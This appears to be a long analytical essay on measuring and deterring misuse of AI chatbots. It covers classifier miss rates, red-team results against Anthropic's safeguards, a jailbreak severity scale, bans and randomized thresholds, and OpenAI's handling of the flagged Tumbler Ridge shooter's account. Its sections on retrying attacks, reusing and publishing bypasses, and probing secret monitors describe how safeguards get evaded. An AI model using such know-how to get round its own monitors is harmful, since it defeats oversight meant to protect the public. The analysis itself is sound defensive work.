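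Many AI companies can impose only mild penalties. If a misuser loses 0.1 when caught, perhaps through the trouble of opening a new account, the operator would have to investigate about 91% of users to deter misuse. A blocked request may carry no penalty at all. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume no penalty for hackers whom a firewall turns away, because firewalls stop too many attempts for anyone to pursue them.

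Deterrence also fails against someone who needs to succeed only once. If a single success is worth 1,000 to an attacker and getting caught is still a loss of 9, deterrence requires investigating more than 99% of users. No realistic rate of investigation would deter this person, so the operator has to detect the attempt or prevent it from succeeding. Deterring less determined people still reduces the number of harmful requests, but those who remain are, on average, harder to catch.

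### When one success is enough

A monitor's miss rate applies to a single attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If the miss rate is 1% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the operator would need a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000.

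Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help either side. If an attacker keeps making the same mistake, the hundredth attempt may be as hopeless as the first. In the extreme case, 1% of attackers always succeed and the rest always fail, so a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success stays at 1% however many times they try. But someone who finds a bypass can reuse it, and the monitor may then miss nearly all of that person's requests. If they publish the bypass, it may miss other people's too. The average miss rate is therefore too high for the long periods when hardly anyone gets through and too low for the short ones when almost anyone can.

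### How often red-teamers broke Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a different measure, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries. The researchers gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The production system's rate was 0.00505 per thousand queries, or about 5 per million, the lowest of the four designs.

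The last column below adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated on the assumption that discoveries occurred independently.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
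| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined (production) | 1 | about 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, so finding one more would have doubled it. If the system were no harder to break than the oldest design, red-teamers would have found at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time. The newer designs' combined results are stronger evidence of improvement. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across these designs, and they would have found that few less than 5% of the time if nothing had improved.

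The tests also differed in ways that the intervals don't reflect. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, which improved the quality of their submissions. That probably made those designs easier to break, so the true improvement may be larger than the figures suggest. The researchers counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This rule would also exclude a red-teamer skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

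None of these rates is a miss rate. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and most of them are steps in an experiment, not separate attempts to get a dangerous answer. Once the attack works, it may work every time. A rate of 5 per million therefore doesn't mean an attacker has a 5 in a million chance of getting help.

The person who broke the production system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants together, including those who failed, spent an estimated 1,736 hours. With only one success, the average effort per vulnerability found could plausibly be anywhere from about 310 hours to nearly 70,000.

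The result also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third design, meaning a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program found some, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The researchers also learned that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, which testing the classifier alone would not reveal.

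### Effort and severity in place of a hit rate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose using the effort needed to evade safeguards to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In their example, a hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to break its safeguards, estimates the effort this requires, and uses a model to calculate how many misusers that effort would deter. The developer repeats the calculation during deployment, so a newly discovered bypass raises the estimated risk immediately.

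Suppose 200 people a year would seek dangerous help if it were easy to get, and that a safeguard requiring 30 hours of skilled work to bypass would discourage all but 4. The safeguard would prevent 98% of the misuse even if the remaining 4 all succeeded, but a hit rate measured on those 4 would be zero. The number of people who would give up is hard to estimate, because red-teamers working for a reward reveal little about a determined attacker's patience. The work required can also drop from 30 hours to a few minutes if somebody posts the method online.

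Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same method works for more kinds of attack |
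| Ease of weaponization | Turning the method into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the method more easily |

Low precision can be a problem for attackers too. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only some work, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones, so the jailbreak gets a lower score for capability gain.

Anthropic can rate a jailbreak above its combined score, for example when there is no quick fix, but not below it. This is a sensible precaution when underrating a jailbreak is more dangerous than overrating it. However, the scores are judgments, and adding them can hide important differences. An extremely harmful method that only one trusted researcher knows scores zero for discoverability, but its rating could change quickly if it leaked.

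The scale helps a company decide which jailbreak to fix first. It can't replace the hit rate in Bayes' rule, because it doesn't measure how many misusers are getting through and covers only reported jailbreaks.

An agreed scale for rating jailbreaks could still make arguments about safeguards more productive. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that supposedly showed the model giving useful information on topics such as cybersecurity and explosives. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Later that month, Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported so far as minor, because they got past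 blocks that its classifiers placed on borderline requests as a precaution. The same screenshots might or might not count as a miss, depending on how "jailbreak" is defined. With an agreed scale, the two sides could argue about how much the answers would help an attacker instead of about the word.

### Making attacks harder to repeat

Adaptation doesn't make a monitor useless, since an operator can adapt too. Closing accounts limits the number of attempts. If every blocked attempt carries a fixed chance of a permanent ban, the probability that an attacker ever succeeds is

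miss rate / [miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × chance of a ban]

With a miss rate of 1% and no bans, an attacker who makes enough independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. A 10% chance of a ban after each blocked attempt reduces the probability of success to about 9%, and a 50% chance reduces it to 2%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has a 62% probability of success when the chance of a ban is 10%, so bans work much better when new accounts are hard to obtain. Since a single flag is too weak to justify closing an account, the operator should base bans on stronger evidence, such as a long series of varied attempts to get the same dangerous answer.

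Attackers learn less from each attempt when the monitor's rules are secret. The simulated spammer in the study by Dalvi and colleagues knew exactly how the filter worked, but a real attacker has to probe a secret monitor and may attract attention by doing so. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because details can leak and outsiders can learn a classifier's behavior from its decisions. The notice that Fable 5's users see after a block helps honest users understand what happened, but it also lets attackers see which attempts failed. An operator could keep the monitor's rules secret and still publish its error rates, so that outsiders can judge its performance.

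Randomizing the threshold makes a monitor harder to probe. It can help against an attacker, but as van Binsbergen and Marx explain, it has no advantage against nature, which doesn't respond to a decision-maker's choices. An attacker who learns exactly where a fixed threshold lies can keep every request just below it. If the operator switches unpredictably between that threshold and a lower one, using each half the time, the monitor will flag half of those requests. The attacker can respond by aiming below the lower threshold, which may make the answers less useful.

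Randomizing the monitor's threshold works only if a flag has consequences, because an attacker who can retry freely will keep trying until the threshold is high. For requests that could contribute to a catastrophe, it is safer to keep a strict threshold for blocking and randomize which of the remaining conversations get a closer review. The attacker then can't count on any particular conversation escaping review, and no dangerous request gets through because the threshold happened to be high.

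Fixing a bypass quickly limits how long misusers can exploit it. Within about three weeks, Anthropic had its new classifier against the Amazon researchers' bypass ready. It has since announced a team to watch around the clock for jailbreak reports and a program for outside researchers to submit them.

Suppose a monitor normally misses 5% of misuse, and every misuser adopts a new bypass as soon as it appears. If the operator blocks the bypass in two days, the average miss rate for the year rises to 5.5%. If blocking it takes 60 days, the average rises to about 21%. Even two days may be enough for someone who has been waiting months for one. If the operator has kept the conversations from those two days, it can run them through the repaired monitor to find out who used the bypass.

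## A worked case: the flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Outsiders rarely learn what happened after an AI company's monitor flagged someone. One exception is the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. A biological weapon could kill far more people, but the case shows the decision an operator faces after a monitor flags an account and a person reviews it.

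### From flag to ban

The most complete official description of the case is a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

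According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the user's conversations about gun violence, which had taken place over several days. Some saw red flags, but management decided against contacting the police. Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources, reported that the user had asked for advice about mass killings at a real, well-known shopping mall, according to paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). If so, the account flagged was the shooter's, but the user had asked about a different place from the one later attacked.

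Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. A monitor that adds up evidence separately for each account would not have counted any evidence from the first account toward the second.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers the account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Expert advice may help reviewers separate dangerous users from harmless ones, while dropping the requirement for specific details lowers the threshold for referral. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*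 (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

The word "imminent" also affects what counts as a miss. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. Their decision could count as a correct rejection if the purpose of a referral is to stop an attack in the next few days, but it was a miss if the purpose is to identify people who may become violent.

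### How likely was an attack?

Reviewers could tell from the conversations that Van Rootselaar had broken OpenAI's rules, but they could only judge the probability that she would attack someone. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate that probability, so the estimate here rests on three assumptions. A "comparable flag" is one that reviewers take seriously enough to consider calling the police.

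1. Between 500 and 50,000 accounts a year receive a comparable flag. The lower figure is close to OpenAI's recent pace of referrals, which is about 800 a year.
2. Between 5 and 50 users a year go on to attack several people.
3. One in ten of those attackers receives a comparable flag beforehand.

Together these give between 0.5 and 5 flagged attackers a year, so the chance that a comparable flag precedes an attack is between 1 in 100 (5 out of 500) and 1 in 100,000 (0.5 out of 50,000). If half of the attackers received a flag, the top of the range would rise to 1 in 20.

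For a service with 500 million users, a comparable flag would raise the odds that a user will attack someone by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That is strong evidence, but even if the resulting probability were 1 in 100, 99 of every 100 flagged users would never attack anyone.

The reported debate among employees suggests that the true chance of an attack was not at the bottom of the range. A company with 50,000 comparable flags a year would receive about 137 a day, and it could hardly gather a dozen people to discuss each one. If there were at most 5,000 such flags a year, the chance of an attack was at least 1 in 10,000. The debate is only a clue, because staff may have discussed the account for another reason, such as an unclear policy.

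### When a report is worth making

To apply the cost rule to a report, an operator must estimate the harm an attack would do. The shooting injured 27 people besides the eight who died, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Suppose that an attack of this size does $100 million of harm, counting each death as about $10 million, and that a report gives the police a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it. Reporting a future attacker then prevents $10 million of harm on average.

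| Chance that the flagged user will attack | Harmless users reported for each attacker | Harm per harmless user at which reporting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | $100 |

The harm a report does depends mostly on how the police respond. If an officer compares a name with existing records and closes the file, the harm may be below $100, so the report is worthwhile anywhere in the range. A visit from officers might do $1,000 to $10,000 of harm, mainly through fear and embarrassment, and whether the report is worthwhile then depends on the unknown probability. If the report leads to an arrest that does $100,000 of harm, it breaks even only at the very top of the range.

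Checking records is useful because the police may know things the company doesn't. According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*, police had previously seized guns from Van Rootselaar because of mental health concerns. If 1 in 4 flagged users who later attack has such a record, compared with 1 in 50 of the others, finding one multiplies the odds of an attack by 12.5. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would become 1 in 8,000, which would justify a visit that does $1,000 of harm. A probability of 1 in 100 would become about 1 in 9.

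The same history is a reason to doubt that a report would have saved anyone. The police had already been worried enough to take guns away, and one of the weapons in the attack was an untraced firearm. They might have acted on a report from OpenAI, or they might have filed it and done nothing. If a report stopped only 1 attack in 100, every figure in the last column would be ten times lower. A $100 records check would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was at least 1 in 10,000.

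On these assumptions, OpenAI should probably have made a limited referral in June 2025, provided the police would begin with their own records. The flag alone would not have justified an arrest. The company can't control what the police do with a referral, but it can agree on a procedure with them in advance. O'Leary's letter promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which would make such an agreement easier.

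A referral can do more than prevent mass attacks. Some flagged users who would never attack a crowd may be in danger of suicide or of hurting a relative, and a careful visit could help them, though a clumsy one could make things worse.

### Why one known outcome misleads

The public knows about this flag because the attack happened. Suppose 5,000 accounts receive comparable flags in a year and two of the users commit attacks. The public would hear about only those two flags, so a flag would seem to be a reliable sign of a coming attack, even though only 1 in 2,500 flagged users committed one.

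Checking whether past attackers had been flagged can help estimate the hit rate but not the precision, which also requires counting the flags that led to nothing. Even the hit rate will look too high if reporters pay more attention to attackers whom an AI company had flagged. The problem resembles verification bias, except that here the attack, rather than the flag, prompts people to investigate.

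Successful referrals distort the record in the other direction. If a police visit persuades someone to abandon a planned attack, the referral looks like a false alarm because no attack followed.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the conversations. A violent scenario that might have been fiction looks like a rehearsal once the reader knows its author killed eight people. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is weaker evidence because everyone who made that judgment knew about the shooting. It still deserves some weight because the company began revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so apparently before the attack.

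A fairer test would be to remove the names from the June 2025 conversations and mix them with conversations from similar accounts whose users did nothing violent. Reviewers who didn't recognize the case would then use the new criteria to decide which accounts to refer. The criteria would look good if the reviewers referred this account and few others, but not if they referred nearly all of them.

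OpenAI may not have long to run such a test with people who haven't seen the text. CP24 reports that on December 3, 2026, a US judge ordered most of the shooter's chat logs to be released on December 8. Outsiders will then be able to judge how alarming the conversations were, but not how unusual.

### The missing counts

To judge this decision fairly, outsiders would need figures on accounts that never made the news.

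| Count | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Accounts that the monitor flags for violence, and how many of them people review | Do reviewers see most of the flags? |
| Accounts banned for violent content | How unusual was Van Rootselaar's account? |
| Referrals, by country and type of threat | How strong must the evidence be before the company calls the police? |
| What the police found after each referral | What share of referrals had good grounds? |
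| Later violence by users whom the company reviewed but did not refer | How many dangerous people do reviewers miss? |
| Attackers who had used the service, with and without a flag | What is the monitor's hit rate? |

The most useful figure for this case is the number of comparable accounts in 2025. If there were 20, reporting them all would have meant at most 19 needless reports, and not reporting them is hard to defend. If there were 20,000, OpenAI's caution is easier to understand. The company could publish this number without identifying anyone.

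Later violence is much harder to count, because a company normally has no way to track people after banning them. Police or independent researchers could check a sample of banned users against criminal records, but they would need to strictly limit who saw the names. Otherwise the study would cause some of the harm that the company had avoided by not referring those users to police.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

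### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI contacted the authorities about users more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, what kinds of threat they concerned, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The total is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI is not sending the police large numbers of reports. But outsiders can't tell whether it refers half of the serious cases or one in a thousand, because they don't know how many accounts were under review.

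OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This is a reasonable complaint, since the replies could help show whether a conversation was a plan or fiction. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither case proves that a referral prevented an attack, although such proof is hard to obtain.

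OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports may provide more figures, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

OpenAI is also adding milder responses. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures do less harm to a novelist than a police visit would, but they are also less likely to stop someone who already has a gun.

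Anthropic has also made referrals, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two within about six weeks. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police nearly four days later. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not charged him by early September. In the other case, a Florida woman wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and deputies arrested her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

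Brinsa objects that Anthropic publishes no threshold for such decisions, but doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent. Both users named a target and mentioned a gun, so even a strict rule might have led to a referral. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with an account like Van Rootselaar's, where the evidence was less specific.

### Should the law require reports?

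Families and survivors want companies to report more readily. They filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026 and 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors who brought the later suits argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account.

There is also an economic argument for a lower bar. A company that reports a harmless customer may lose that customer and others who hear about it. If it fails to report an attacker, most of the harm falls on strangers. The company therefore has a reason to report too little, but lawsuits give it a reason to take the victims' losses into account.

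A commentary in News Arena India proposes a narrow duty to warn, which would apply only after an AI system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Human review would keep the monitor's raw false alarms from reaching the police. But such a duty might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge, where reviewers examined the account and saw no credible and imminent plan. The law's effect would depend on how it defined "credible".

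Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, was introduced in June 2026. It would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that companies would also have to publish safety plans, including statistics on flags. The bill does not include a duty to report, but its new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

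British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill was before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). In California, a bill called the PAUSE Act would require operators of companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions", including statements of intent to harm others, according to the California State Assembly.

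In the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against Bill C-34, fears that the bill would produce too many reports. He notes that companies would have to disclose any criteria they use for passing conversations to the police. Because the penalties are large and the obligations unclear, companies may send "false positives" to be safe. The police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a court's permission to see, and users might avoid talking about crime, politics or their own mental health.

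The cost rule shows how strong this incentive could become under a badly designed law. Suppose a company had to pay $10 million for each attacker it failed to report, while each report cost it $10. It would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in a million chance of attacking, which is a tenth of the lowest estimate for accounts like Van Rootselaar's. The company would report all of those users and many less worrying ones, because it would not have to pay for the harm its reports did to people who posed no threat.

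This is a good argument against punishing companies for every attacker they miss. It is weaker against Bill C-34 as introduced, which would require companies to disclose their criteria but not to report anyone. The published statistics could also supply some of the missing counts, which would show whether companies were reporting too much.

Over-reporting could also make monitoring less effective. If people learn that typing violent thoughts into a chatbot may lead to a police visit, some will stop doing it. That would spare harmless users a frightening visit, but monitoring would also miss some dangerous users.

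### Where weapons of mass destruction differ

Mass shootings happen every year, so researchers can compare what attackers wrote beforehand with what harmless people write. With better counts, they could narrow the current range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. But researchers have no past cases of an AI-assisted attack with a weapon of mass destruction to learn from.

Suppose a company followed up 10,000 flagged biology conversations and found that none had led to an attack. By the rule of three, the chance of an attack after such a flag could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or it could be practically zero. If an attack would do $10 trillion of harm and a report had a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it, then at the higher estimate reporting would break even if it did $300 million of harm to each harmless user reported. If the chance were practically zero, reporting would break even only if it did almost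 no harm to them. This range is too wide for the calculation to give a useful answer, although the same calculation supported a records check and ruled out most arrests in the Tumbler Ridge case.

The evidence in the conversations is different too. Van Rootselaar described violence, but if a company reported people over biology questions, most of the harmless ones would be scientists, and an officer would have little basis for telling them apart from an attacker.

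Refusing to answer can do more to prevent a biological attack than to prevent a shooting. Someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may be unable to continue without the answer. A person who already has a gun can attack without a chatbot's help, so a referral to the police may be the company's best chance to prevent the shooting.
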